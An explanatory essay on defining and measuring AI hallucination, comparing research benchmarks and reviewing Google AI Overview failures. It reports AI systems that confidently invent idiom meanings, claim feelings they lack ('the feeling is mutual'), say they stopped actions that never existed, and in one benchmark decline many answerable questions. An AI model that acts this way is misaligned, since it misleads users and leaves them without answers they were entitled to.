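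In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) also replace the single correct output with a set of acceptable ones. They show that the theorem still holds, so every model fails on infinitely many inputs. But infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but people would ask it one of them only about once in a million times.

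Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired. Their proof relies on a program that memorises questions and answers, and the data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. The proof also assumes that every answer in the training data is acceptable. So the result doesn't show that anyone can build such a model, but it does show that the impossibility theorem cannot explain how often today's models make errors.

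Bowen Xu still thinks hallucination is inevitable, for a less technical reason. A system that is useful on new questions has to generalise from past experience, and the future may not resemble the past. Training it to answer "I don't know" to every new question would avoid the errors but also make it useless for sums it had never seen.

### Who chooses the reference world?

For an open question, there is no complete W that anyone can look up. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a limited, dated source instead, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. Answers are then judged on whether they are consistent with that source. If the source contains an error, a model that gives the correct fact will be marked as hallucinating.

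The choice of W can also favour whoever makes it. Suppose a shop's chatbot quotes last year's price because the shop never updated its database. If the shop uses the database as W, the answer counts as accurate. A customer who has to pay the current price would choose a different W. The framework cannot be used to decide who is right, but it makes the shop's choice visible.

HalluWorld avoids this difficulty by using artificial or tightly controlled environments: simple grid worlds, chess positions and computer terminals. A program has access to the full state of each grid or chessboard, so it can label the answers without human judges. A person still has to choose the policy. In some of the grid worlds, notice boards contradict what the agent has seen, and under the policy, the agent should trust its own observations. Liu and colleagues found that models consistently relied on such statements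 over direct observation. The same answers would have been correct if the policy had been to trust the notice boards.

Even with W and P fixed, one overall rate can combine very different errors. In the grid worlds, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an overall hallucination rate of 5.0%. It was wrong on 0.4% of questions that tested whether it could read the current scene, but on 25.3% of questions about cause and effect, such as what would happen after an action. Many people would call the cause-and-effect errors bad reasoning rather than hallucinations.

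### Splitting an answer into claims

An evaluator also has to decide what an answer claims. Bang and colleagues use language models to do this for long answers. Their example is a sentence saying that the Japanese Empress's flag has a chrysanthemum design similar to another flag's but is smaller, has a white background and is also square. They break it into three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum design, its background is white, and it is square. These claims leave out the size comparison. If that comparison were the sentence's only error, all three claims would be true and the evaluator would miss it.

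Some claims are only implied. The agent on the payment page never wrote that a button with the identifier "submit-btn" existed. Liu and colleagues inferred the claim from its attempt to click the button. This seems reasonable, but evaluators need some limit on what they infer, because almost any sentence depends on unstated assumptions.

If one false claim is enough to make an answer a hallucination, longer answers are more likely to count as hallucinations. If each claim had a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with one claim would count as a hallucination 2% of the time, and an answer with 50 claims about 64% of the time. For long answers, Bang and colleagues instead report the average share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The best model they tested, GPT-4o, averaged 71%. Most of its long answers would presumably have failed a test that allowed no unsupported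 claims.

### Hedged and unknown claims

Liu and colleagues say that evaluators should not treat "X is likely true" as equivalent to "X is true". Their definition excludes such hedged statements unless the model makes a claim that could be proved false, such as "X is 70% likely". Even that is hard to prove false from one case, since things with a 70% chance often fail to happen. An evaluator would need either a W that contains the correct probabilities or many similar statements to check for calibration.

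Under this definition, a model can easily avoid hallucinating by putting "probably" in front of everything. Definitions that require confidence have the same gap. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "hallucination" for a confident incorrect response, so "I don't know" never counts as one. Only 35% of the recent hallucination papers it examined define the word this way. The paper also re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods on two language models and found that they mostly measured expressed uncertainty, giving higher scores to "I don't know" than to confident errors. A tool that does this will flag cautious answers and miss many of the confident errors that people most need to catch.

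Bang and colleagues count refusals separately from wrong answers, which shows when a model is too cautious. On their short Wikipedia questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B declined to answer 57% of the time and was wrong in 27% of the answers it did give. GPT-4o declined only 4% of the time and was wrong in 45% of its answers. Llama hallucinated less by this measure, but GPT-4o correctly answered 53% of all the questions, compared with Llama's 32%.

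The label "unknown" causes a different problem, because it can keep a made-up answer from counting as a hallucination. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, someone asks for the capital of Freedonia, a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film. The model names a capital and adds that Freedonia has two million people. According to the retrieved document, the country is fictional and has no real capital, so the first claim is false. Liu and colleagues label the population "unknown" because nothing in W settles it. If the model had given only this made-up population, its answer would not be a hallucination under their rule.

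An evaluator can close this gap by declaring W complete, so that anything missing from it is false. Liu and colleagues' rules for the TechCorp example describe the article as complete. But a true statement that a company's head office is in Leeds would then count as false whenever the article leaves it out. Bang and colleagues' narrower solution is to count unverifiable answers as hallucinations when the question is known to have an answer. They also count any information the model provides about invented things, such as the Storyhouse bookshop, as a hallucination.

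HalluWorld includes questions that the available evidence cannot settle, where the correct response is "can't determine". It counts a definite answer to such a question as a hallucination, even if the answer turns out to be true. This goes beyond the rule that a hallucination must be a false claim, unless a definite answer also implies that the evidence is sufficient. On that reading, the model that said Freedonia has two million people made a false claim after all, because its answer implied some basis for the number.

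## Does an irrelevant answer count as a hallucination?

Someone planning a trip to Tbilisi wants to check that it is the capital of Georgia. They ask an AI system, "What is the capital of Georgia?" and it replies, "Atlanta". That answer is correct for the US state but useless to the traveller, who meant the country.

The reply is irrelevant but not a fabrication, because the system has not invented anything. Several surveys of hallucination research have a category that seems to cover it. Both Google and Liu and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly and would probably exclude this reply, though that depends on how it is worded.

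### Comparing the answer with the request

IBM's *What are AI hallucinations?* (2026), an explainer for the general public, opens by defining hallucinations as plausible outputs that are "factually wrong, irrelevant or entirely fabricated". "Atlanta" meets this definition because it is irrelevant to the traveller. Later, though, IBM limits the term to false or fabricated information that a system generates confidently, and "Atlanta" is neither false nor fabricated. IBM also lists three types of hallucination: factual errors, answers that the supplied material doesn't support, and self-contradictions. An irrelevant answer fits none of them, so IBM may have used "irrelevant" loosely in the opening sentence.

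Some researchers have deliberately included irrelevance. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) use "input-conflicting hallucination" for an output that deviates from what the user supplied, whether an instruction or material such as a document to summarise. They say that when the output conflicts with the instruction, the model has typically misunderstood what the user wants. But their examples all show conflicts with supplied material, such as a summary that changes the name of the writer's friend from Hill to Lucas.

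In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Huang, Yu and colleagues give an example of a misunderstood instruction. A user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. They call this "instruction inconsistency" and class it as a faithfulness hallucination, even though the reply is true. They exclude deviations that serve safety guidelines, so they don't count refusing a malicious request as a hallucination. Later surveys, including *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), have similar categories.

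The translation example is easier to judge than the Georgia one because anyone who reads the request can see that the user wanted Spanish. But someone who reads only "What is the capital of Georgia?" and "Atlanta" will see a reasonable question with a correct answer.

NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, prefers the word "confabulation" to "hallucination". Its main definition covers false content that a system presents confidently. NIST then adds "generated outputs that diverge from the prompts or other input", although a shorter definition earlier in the document leaves this out. The Paris reply clearly diverges from its prompt. "Atlanta" diverges from what the traveller meant, but not from the words they typed. If they had mentioned their flight to Tbilisi earlier in the conversation, that message would be part of the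 input and "Atlanta" would diverge from it. Whether "Atlanta" counts as confabulation under NIST's wording therefore depends on what else the traveller typed.

### How far the broad definition extends

Once a definition covers answers that fail to meet a request, it is hard to say which failures it should leave out. Li and colleagues count a response as a faithfulness hallucination if it fails to satisfy at least one instruction i in the query's set of instructions, I(q):

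∃ i ∈ I(q) : LLM(q) ⊭ i

The symbol ⊭ means "does not satisfy". Under this rule, a correct answer to only half of a two-part question is a hallucination, though Li and colleagues consider a partial failure less serious than a complete one.

*HAD* (2025), which describes models trained to detect hallucinations, defines the term more broadly. Its categories include doing the wrong type of task, as in the Paris example, and missing a requirement about format, length, subject or tone. A cheerful reply to someone who asked for a formal one would therefore be a hallucination, though calling it that seems to tell a reader little.

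Zhang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly. They call it ambiguity when a model asked for the capital of France replies "The capital of a European country", and incompleteness when a model announces four steps for changing a tyre but gives only two. They treat both as separate from hallucination, although neither reply gives the user what they asked for. Li and colleagues' rule would seem to count both, so researchers who agree that irrelevant answers can be hallucinations still disagree about unhelpful ones.

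### Intent hallucination

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) makes the most detailed case for counting irrelevant answers as hallucinations. It uses the term "intent hallucination" for an answer that fails to address part of a query or responds to something the query doesn't contain, whether or not the answer is factually accurate.

They start by dividing a query into "intent constraints", which are short statements that each give one requirement. For a query q, the full set of constraints is

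C(q) = C_m(q) ∪ C_i(q) ∪ C_o(q)

where the three parts are the mandatory, important and optional constraints. Ideally, the model would answer as if it had been given exactly this set. In practice, it often answers as if it had been given a different set, Ĉ(q), in which a constraint is missing or has been replaced. The answer y_h that the user receives is then drawn from

y_h ~ P(· | Ĉ(q))

instead of from P(· | C(q)).

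The traveller's question has two constraints: the answer must name a capital, and the capital must be that of the country of Georgia. A system would write "Atlanta" if the second constraint were about the US state. "Atlanta" satisfies this substituted set of constraints, Ĉ(q), so nothing in the answer looks wrong. However, Ĉ(q) only describes the answer. Hao and colleagues infer the substitution from what the model writes and do not look for it inside the model.

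They say this can happen through omission, where the model ignores part of the query, or misinterpretation, where it responds to something that isn't there. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, the model may make one up and summarise that.

### The Constraint Score

To detect these errors, Hao and colleagues have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, break each query into constraints. It first checks that the query includes everything needed to answer it. Places, times, subjects and actions become mandatory constraints, and qualifiers and quantities become important ones. Everything else, including exclusions, is optional. GPT-4o then decides whether the answer y satisfies each constraint c, and records S(c, y) as 1 for yes or 0 for no. The score is

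CS(q, y) = 10 × [Σ_g α_g Σ_{c ∈ C_g(q)} S(c, y)] / [Σ_g α_g |C_g(q)|]

Here g runs over the three types of constraint, |C_g(q)| is the number of constraints of type g, and α_g is their weight, which is 3 for mandatory, 2 for important and 1 for optional. The score is the weighted share of constraints that the answer satisfies, on a scale from 0 to 10. Hao and colleagues count only a 10 as "perfect", and treat 9 or more as strong adherence, 7 to 8 as partial adherence, and lower scores as a sign of major intent hallucination.

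One test question asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o began its list with Ferdinand Magellan and added that he was originally from Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag.

Suppose the judge finds four mandatory constraints (explorers, European, sailed around the world, before the 18th century), one important constraint (three names) and one optional constraint (the excluded birthplaces). The total weight is 4 × 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. If the list breaks only the birthplace rule, it scores 10 × 14/15, or about 9.3, which counts as "strong adherence" even though Hao and colleagues chose the example to illustrate intent hallucination. The list would still not be counted as a perfect answer.

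The example also contains a factual error. Magellan was killed in the Philippines in 1521 and the surviving crew completed the voyage without him, so he doesn't belong on a list of people who sailed around the world, wherever he was born. An ordinary fact-check could have caught this, yet Hao and colleagues use a near-identical question, about explorers from Spain, to show how an answer can be "factually accurate" and still hallucinated. If the judge also marked the voyage condition as unsatisfied, the score would fall to about 7.3.

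The score would probably do worse on the traveller's question. GPT-4o would extract "name the capital" and "of Georgia" from the words alone, and "Atlanta" satisfies both, so that answer could score 10 out of 10. The method is designed to find parts of a query that an answer doesn't address, and it can't detect a wrong choice between two meanings unless the query shows which one the person intended.

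### What the tests found

Hao and colleagues built FAITHQA, a set of 20,068 test queries. GPT-4 wrote the queries, and a language model and human experts then checked them. To test omission, they used questions with several conditions, plus requests for stories and poems with rules such as a fixed number of words per line. To test misinterpretation, they gave a model a task that needed several pieces of text but left one out. The correct response was to ask for the missing text or decline the task.

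They tested seven models on samples of these queries. The table shows how often the answers were perfect.

| Task | Lowest of the seven models | GPT-4o | Highest of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with several conditions | 20% | 49% | 57% |
| Stories | 8% | 38% | 38% |
| Poems | 7% | 40% | 60% |
| Judging a response, with one text missing | 7% | 9% | 29% |
| Relating three articles, with one missing | 7% | 12% | 22% |
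| Summarising three articles, with one missing | 4% | 6% | 11% |

Even the best model missed something in more than 40% of the factual questions. Hao and colleagues conclude that models do worse as the number of conditions grows. On factual questions, the share of perfect answers was lower for hard questions than for easy ones on the same subject in 16 of 21 comparisons, and higher in the other five. But the hard questions were also about less well-known subjects, so the extra conditions may not explain the whole drop.

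Hao and colleagues report the percentage of hallucinated answers to factual questions that were factually accurate, which is the most relevant figure for defining hallucination. It ranged from 14.1% for Claude 3.5 to 97.6% for Llama 3 8B, both on hard technology questions. GPT-4o's figures were between 30.0% and 63.5%, depending on the subject and difficulty.

However, Hao and colleagues seem to interpret the percentages the opposite way in their discussion. Larger models had lower percentages than smaller models in the same family, and they say this makes the larger models' errors harder to find by checking facts. If the percentages show how many flawed answers were accurate, lower ones should make the errors easier to find. On either interpretation, some models' flawed answers were mostly true and others' were mostly false. A fact-check would therefore miss many failures, but the paper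 doesn't clearly establish which models' failures it would miss most often.

### How much the tests say about misreading

FAITHQA provides less evidence about misread questions than the word "misinterpretation" suggests. About three-quarters of its queries test misinterpretation, all by removing content. None of these gives the model a complete question with two plausible meanings. In a breakdown of GPT-4o's failures on tasks with a missing article, 81% to 95% involved inventing the article, depending on the subject. Even a narrow definition of hallucination would include such fabrication.

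One failure is closer to a misreading. Hao and colleagues gave models an article and a response and asked them to judge how well the response answered a query, but left out the query. GPT-4o instead judged how well the response summarised the article. It replaced the task with one it could do with the text available, and its judgment of the summary may have been reasonable.

GPT-4o was also one of the models being tested as well as the judge. The researchers repeated some of the scoring with Claude 3 and got very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.93, so bias towards its own answers is less of a worry. They also compared the Constraint Score with human scores on 1,000 answers. Its mean squared error (the average of the squared differences from the human scores) was 0.50, against 4.72 when a model simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. But the human judges were told to calculate a Constraint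 Score themselves, so the agreement shows that GPT-4o can apply the scoring method much as people do, and is weaker evidence that the method measures what users want.

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering, so the percentages shouldn't be read as current error rates. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* depends less on a list of constraints. It compares how much a model's answers vary when people want different things with how much they vary when people ask for the same thing in different words. Among the five LLaMA and Gemma models it covers, the larger ones usually responded more to intent, but the gains were uneven and often modest.

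### The case for a narrower word

In May 2024, Google said it had built AI Overviews to show only information that top web results support, so they "generally don't 'hallucinate'" or make things up as other language-model products might. It said errors usually come from misread queries, misread language on web pages, or a lack of good information. On this account, if a user asked for the capital of Georgia, meaning the country, and the overview answered "Atlanta" with a link to a page about the US state, it would have misread the query without hallucinating.

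This distinction helps in choosing a fix. Google improved its detection of nonsensical queries, such as one about how many rocks to eat, so that it would not show overviews for them. To deal with unreliable sources, it limited its use of satire and of user-generated content that could give misleading advice.

The narrow definition also suited Google. People had spent the previous week sharing odd and wrong overviews on social media, and the company could admit the errors while saying that its product generally didn't hallucinate, which is AI's best-known fault. Google also uses the term more narrowly than many researchers do. An overview that misreads a web page and reports something the page doesn't say would count as a hallucination under most definitions based on faithfulness, but Google lists such misreadings among the other causes of error. IBM gives an overview's suggestion to put glue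 on pizza as an example of hallucination, while Google attributes such advice to unhelpful content from discussion forums.

Liu and colleagues have a more principled reason for excluding irrelevance. They reserve "hallucination" for false claims and say explicitly that not every wrong answer is one. In their Freedonia example, they call the claim about the country's population irrelevant but still label it only by whether it is true. They classify ignoring the user's goal separately, as a failure to follow instructions.

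The Georgia answer doesn't fit that last category very well, because the system misunderstood the traveller's goal more than it ignored it. What the traveller asked is also part of the reference world, so a false claim about it is a hallucination. An example would be the system replying "You asked about the US state" when the traveller had mentioned Tbilisi.

A bare "Atlanta" is harder to label because it isn't a complete sentence. An evaluator has to expand it into a claim, and Liu and colleagues let the evaluator decide how. "Atlanta is the capital of Georgia" is false if "Georgia" has the traveller's meaning and true if it has the system's. The table compares four possible replies. Its last column uses Zhang and colleagues' idea of conflict with the user's input and assumes that the input includes what the traveller meant.

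| Reply to the traveller | Makes a false claim? | Conflicts with the request? |
|---|---|---|
| "Atlanta" | Depends on which Georgia the evaluator writes into the claim | Yes |
| "Atlanta is the capital of the US state of Georgia" | No | Yes |
| "The capital of the country of Georgia is Atlanta" | Yes | No, it addresses the right question but gets the fact wrong |
| "Tbilisi if you mean the country, Atlanta if you mean the US state" | No | No |

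The second reply shows the disagreement most clearly, because it is true and irrelevant whichever Georgia the evaluator has in mind. It is also much less likely to mislead than a bare "Atlanta", because the traveller can see at once that it is about the wrong Georgia. Some of GPT-4o's answers in Hao and colleagues' tests also made the mismatch obvious. When asked for festivals celebrated only in England, the model suggested Midsummer, which it said is widely celebrated in Scandinavia. Hao and colleagues count this as an intent hallucination, but a reader would easily spot it.

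Test designers often settle this without discussing it, by storing one correct answer for each question. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes instructions for judges that define hallucination fairly narrowly, as a claim that explicitly contradicts the reference answer, contradicts itself or gets a specific detail wrong. A vague wrong answer is merely incorrect. The definition doesn't mention relevance, but if a question asks for the capital of Georgia and the stored answer is "Tbilisi", a judge would probably decide that "Atlanta" contradicts it and mark a hallucination. The judge would probably mark "Tbilisi" instead if the test writer had meant the US state and stored "Atlanta".

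### What the choice changes

The reported hallucination rate depends on whether irrelevant answers count. Suppose a company checks 1,000 answers and finds 20 with false claims and another 30 that are true but answer the wrong question. Its hallucination rate is 2% under a narrow definition that counts only false claims and 5% under a broad one that counts both. If it then halved the number of false answers but not the misreadings, 40 of every 1,000 answers would still be false or irrelevant. The company could report a 50% reduction in hallucinations under the narrow definition, but only 20% under the broad one.

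The best argument for counting irrelevant answers as hallucinations is that a true answer to the wrong question can be as useless as a false one, and a company that counts only false claims has less reason to fix irrelevant answers. The word's history also supports counting them, since translation researchers used it for output unrelated to the source.

An evaluator can apply the narrow definition without knowing what the user meant. They can look up whether Atlanta is the capital of the US state of Georgia, but they need the traveller, or at least more of the conversation, to find out whether the question was about the state or the country. The narrow definition also separates errors that need different fixes. In an example from *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024), a user asks how many times the letter "t" appears in "Artificial Intelligence",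 and the model describes the branches of AI research. When the user rewords the question, the model understands it but miscounts, so rewording fixes only the first error. The paper calls both errors hallucinations, but labels the first "input-conflicting" and the second "fact-conflicting".

Lin and colleagues, who also use the broad definition, trace some of these errors to vaguely worded goals and suggest that the system ask the user what they meant. Asking would help the traveller, but it would do little about an invented dissertation title, where the question was clear and the model lacked the answer.

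Even if irrelevant answers count as hallucinations, they can be measured separately from unsupported ones. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a filter that checks whether an answer is supported by a source text and whether it is relevant to the user's question. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives an example in which the source text names the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for Japan's. "The capital of Japan is London" fails the grounding check because the source doesn't support it. "The capital of UK is London" passes that check but fails the relevance check. AWS described both kinds of failure as hallucinations when it launched the filter, but customers who see the two results can tell them apart.

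"The capital of Georgia is Atlanta" might well pass both checks if the system had retrieved a page about the US state, because the page would support the answer and the answer uses the same words as the question. A relevance check given only the query has no more information about what the traveller meant than the system that misread it.

The choice of definition also affects when a checker can catch an error. In an example from *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a user asks for a flight from London to Paris. The AI agent searches for flights to Berlin, finds one, and tells the user that it goes to Paris. The final message is false, so it counts as a hallucination under any of these definitions. Under the paper's instructions, checkers also count conflicts with the user's intent as hallucinations and mark the earliest turn where one occurs, which here is the search for Berlin. A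 checker that looked only for false statements could miss the search, because a search doesn't state anything, and would flag the problem only after the agent described the flight.

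## How have AI search answers misread what people typed?

On Friday 22 May 2026, many people searched Google for "disregard", expecting a definition, and got an irrelevant AI Overview such as "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh." The system had treated the word as an instruction to a chatbot.

Three days earlier, at its I/O developer conference, Google had announced a redesign that makes its search engine more conversational. Several articles, including Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* (2026), connected the two events.

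Screenshots of odd AI answers are weak evidence on their own. When AI Overviews gave faulty answers in May 2024, Google said that a large number of the screenshots were faked, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. But in 2026, reporters at several technology sites searched for "disregard" themselves and got the same kind of reply.

### The replies and the words affected

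Wccftech's *Searching For The Term “disregard” Breaks Google Search, See For Yourself* describes four tries that produced four differently worded replies. One began "Message ignored!" and another "Message disregarded", and all four offered further help. PhoneArena's *AI may have broken Google in the funniest way you can imagine* reports the reply "Message received!"

Android Authority had similar trouble with "remember", "start", "finished", "ignore" and "forget", and other reporters reported the same with "stop", "dismiss" and "cancel". In screenshots India TV (2026) collected from social media, the overview for "forget" included a question about whether the user wanted to "wipe the slate clean", and the one for "disappointed" included sympathy and advice to "take a breath". Futurism typed "love me" and got "I love you! Consider me your go-to digital confidante."

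Someone could send each of these as a complete message to another person. Most are commands, but "finished" and "disappointed" are not.

Android Authority found that adding "definition" to the query didn't help, and 9to5Google's *Google’s AI Overviews break the dictionary when you use words like ‘disregard’* found that it didn't always help. The ambiguity of a single word therefore doesn't fully explain these misreadings, since hardly anyone who types "disregard definition" is giving an order.

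Futurism also describes another mistake, in which a user typed "deferent" and the overview told them that they were probably thinking of "deferent or deferential", which people often confuse with "different". The overview defined none of the three words, and one of its suggested corrections was the word the user had typed.

### Where the definition went

Before AI Overviews, Google usually answered a one-word search with its own dictionary box or a featured snippet (a short extract from a website such as Merriam-Webster's). By May 2026, AI Overviews seemed to have completely replaced both for these searches, according to 9to5Google.

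People who searched for the affected words saw a chatbot's reply where they expected a definition. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reported that a lot of blank space came with the reply. People had to scroll down to reach links to online dictionaries. Google sometimes pushed these links further down by placing a group of news articles about the fault above them.

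MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* found less blank space on phones than on computers. MacRumors also searched for the word on Kagi, a rival search engine, which showed the definition immediately.

The overview responded to "disregard" as if it were an order. The dictionary links below it on the same page are evidence that Google's ordinary search had correctly handled it as a word to look up.

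### Differences between users

Many people never saw the fault. Scott Younker, who wrote the Tom's Guide article, couldn't reproduce it on his computer. On his phone, "disregard" failed but "ignore" and "dismiss" worked. One of his colleagues had the problem with a work account but not with a personal one. Another got the bad replies in AI Mode, including "No problem. I've stopped the current action."

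PhoneArena's reporter got the wrong reply on one account and when logged out, but a normal definition on his main account. When Engadget's staff searched in Incognito Mode, in which the browser doesn't use saved history, Google gave the correct definition once and a chatbot reply the next time.

The random choice of tokens can explain why the wording kept changing. PhoneArena suggested it might also explain why some people got a definition, and thought a quick fix by Google was less likely. But if one account kept getting definitions while another kept getting chatbot replies, chance would not explain the difference well. Google may have been running different versions of the feature for different users, as companies often do when they test or repair software.

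### Google's explanation and the fix

Google told reporters that afternoon that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that it would release a fix soon. That description fits the queries "stop" and "cancel" but not "disappointed".

The company also told MacRumors and Tom's Guide that the fault was unrelated to the redesign it had announced at I/O. Futurism offered some independent support for this when it wrote that the problem had lasted for more than a week, which would mean it began before the announcement. But the same article said it was unclear when the odd replies began, so the dates don't settle whether the redesign was involved.

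Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave a fuller explanation on the podcast *AI Inside* in June. According to PPC Land (2026), she said that Google had been expanding its definitions to many more words and languages. The AI treated some of the newly covered words as instructions. She said of "ignore" that "the system thought it was a command instead of a definition."

Her explanation fits Google's earlier denial, because the expansion of definitions was a separate change from the new search box. It also fits the reports that most of the affected searches were single words. The explanation and the denial both come from Google, though, and outsiders can't inspect the system to check them.

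Searches for "disregard" soon showed the word's definition again. India TV reported the change on 23 May and said Google had reportedly paused the overview. Two days later, India TV (2026) described a compact, dictionary-style answer at the top of the page. Reid confirmed in June that Google had found and fixed the bug.

### "You mean a lot to me"

In June, AI Overviews could still misread whole phrases. A Reddit user searched for "you mean a lot to me", expecting to learn what the phrase implies, and an AI Overview replied that "the feeling is mutual". The usual results about the phrase's meaning were further down the page.

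Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, repeated the search and got similar replies. He then tried other affectionate phrases. Some overviews replied affectionately, some explained the phrase, and some suggested songs with a matching title. It is reasonable to guess that the user wants a song, since people often search for a line they half remember. Mehta found that affectionate replies were more common for generic phrases than for idioms.

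He also typed the same kind of message into the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. Their replies thanked him but sounded more professional than friendly, and ChatGPT and Claude pointed out that they were only AIs. The search engine's answer was more affectionate than the chatbots' replies, even though someone who types "you mean a lot to me" into a chatbot is much more likely to be addressing it.

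Mehta wrote on 15 June that a fix had "yet to come". This seems to contradict India TV and Reid, but they were mainly describing dictionary words, while he was describing phrases. Google may have fixed the definitions without changing how overviews handled sentences that sound like personal messages.

### "How many rocks should I eat?"

In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews across the United States, users found that it recommended eating one rock a day, supposedly for nutritional value. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* lists this advice among several bizarre answers from that month.

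The question and the answer were both about eating rocks, so the system had not misread the question as it later misread "disregard". The problem was the source, a joke article from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* that a geology software company had republished on its website.

Google said that practically nobody had searched for advice on eating rocks before the screenshots spread, and that very few web pages seriously discussed it. It called this shortage a "data void". People have little reason to write a serious page advising against eating rocks, so a joke can easily become one of the best matches for the question. This joke was also on a company's website, where a reader might not expect satire.

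According to Google, the overview "faithfully linked" to that website. The advice was false, but the model did not invent it. The same was true of the later overview that repeated an April Fool's story about bees powering computers.

It is harder to say what people wanted from this search. Google suspected that some of the strange searches that month were attempts to produce errors, and anyone who asked about rocks was probably joking or testing the system. A sensible answer to the literal question would still have been "none". An obvious joke might also have been fine, but the overview presented the advice as fact.

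The question also implies that there is a right number of rocks to eat. Other searches that month had a similar flaw. Fortune (2024) reported that when people asked about the health benefits of running with scissors, the overview called it good cardio exercise. A question about benefits implies that there are some, and the overview gave one without mentioning the obvious danger.

Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes, including the limits on satire and the better detection of nonsensical queries. It also restricted overviews for types of query where they had not been helpful. The company said it tries to make changes that improve broad groups of searches, including ones it has not seen yet, rather than only correcting individual queries.

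### Invented idioms

In April 2025, people discovered that they could make up a saying, type it into Google with the word "meaning" after it, and get an explanation. The best-known example came from the historian Greg Jenner, who tried "You can't lick a badger twice". Google's AI overview explained that you can't trick the same person twice. Wired reported several more, including "a loose dog won't surf", which supposedly meant that something was unlikely to happen.

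None of these idioms existed. The system correctly recognised that users were asking what a saying meant, but it accepted the false premise that the saying was real. 9to5Google mentions a similar error among the feature's earlier mistakes, when AI Overviews described "blinker fluid" as real. Blinker fluid is a joke among mechanics, who send beginners to buy it.

The explanation of the badger phrase is plausible, since "lick" can mean "defeat" and someone hearing the phrase for the first time might guess something similar. The overview would have been useful and honest if it had said that the search found no such idiom, but that the words might suggest a warning about repeating a trick. Instead, it fabricated an idiom by presenting a guess as an established meaning.

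Under Liu and colleagues' rule, an evaluator might label the meaning "unknown", because no dictionary has a definition of the phrase that could contradict the overview. But the overview also falsely claimed that the phrase was an idiom. Bang and colleagues' definition leads to the same conclusion more directly, because the idiom, like the Storyhouse bookshop, does not exist.

Google told Wired that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited material on the web. This describes the rocks answer well, since the systems found a page and the overview repeated it. It explains less about the badger answer, because Jenner had only just made up the phrase and presumably no page explained it, even as a joke.

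### How the failures compare

The table shows what went wrong in each search. For the last two, the second column gives the ordinary meaning of the words, although the people who typed them were often testing the system.

| Search | Intended reading | System's reading | Output | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Disregard" (May 2026) | Define this word | An order to a chatbot | A promise to ignore the last message | Irrelevant |
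| "You mean a lot to me" (June 2026) | Explain this phrase | A personal message | "The feeling is mutual" | Irrelevant |
| "How many rocks should I eat?" (May 2024) | How many rocks are good for me, if any? | The same question, taken seriously | One a day | False, but faithful to a satirical source |
| "You can't lick a badger twice" (April 2025) | What does this saying mean, if anything? | Explain this real idiom | An invented meaning | Fabricated |

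Google's 2024 statement that AI Overviews generally don't make things up is therefore easier to defend for the rocks than for the badger.

The irrelevant replies are less clear-cut than the table suggests, because some also contain false claims. AI Mode replied that it had "stopped the current action" when there was no action to stop, and "The feeling is mutual" contains the claim that the system has a feeling. Others, such as "How can I help you today?", make no claim.

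Refreshing the page might replace a reply that contained a false claim with one that did not. An evaluator who counts only false claims as hallucinations would count the first reply but not the second, even though neither told the person what "disregard" means.

The cases also differ in how much the user's extra words helped. Adding "meaning" to a made-up saying was enough to get an explanation of it, while adding "definition" to a word in every English dictionary often failed to get one. Making a request more explicit can correct a misreading, but it doesn't help if the system ignores the extra word or the request rests on a false premise.

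### Searches since then

Google has confirmed a specific fix for only one of the four failures, the one involving dictionary words. Its 2024 changes were meant to prevent answers like the one about rocks, but the answers about invented idioms appeared a year later, so Google's systems evidently still failed to detect some nonsensical queries. In its comment to Wired, Google explained the idiom answers but didn't promise to stop them.

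A newly invented saying would be a better test of progress than repeating the famous searches. Many web pages now explain that the rock advice was satire and that the badger idiom is fake, so an overview can give the correct answer even if it handles such questions no better than before.

AI Overviews still sometimes address people as a chatbot would. In *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, Schwartz (2026) describes typing what looked like random letters into Google in October 2026. The overview replied that "your message might have been a typo or random keyboard input" and asked what he needed. "Message" is a word for chat, not search, but this time the system interpreted the input correctly and did not invent a meaning for it. Schwartz, who has covered search engines for many years, thought the behaviour was probably not new. He also found that overviews try to answer some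 queries that contain typos.

Google has meanwhile given AI-written definitions more space. Schwartz (2026) reported in November, in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default*, that definition searches now show the full overview without a click on "Show more". When he searched for "define expandable", the overview filled the screen, and he had to scroll to reach the web results.

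## Why does a misread question get a confident answer?

An AI system can misread a question and still do everything else correctly, as in the example of the handball fan who asked about Euro 2024. Hedging and inconsistent answers usually occur when the system has trouble answering, so they may not appear when it has misread the question.

### Where a misreading can enter

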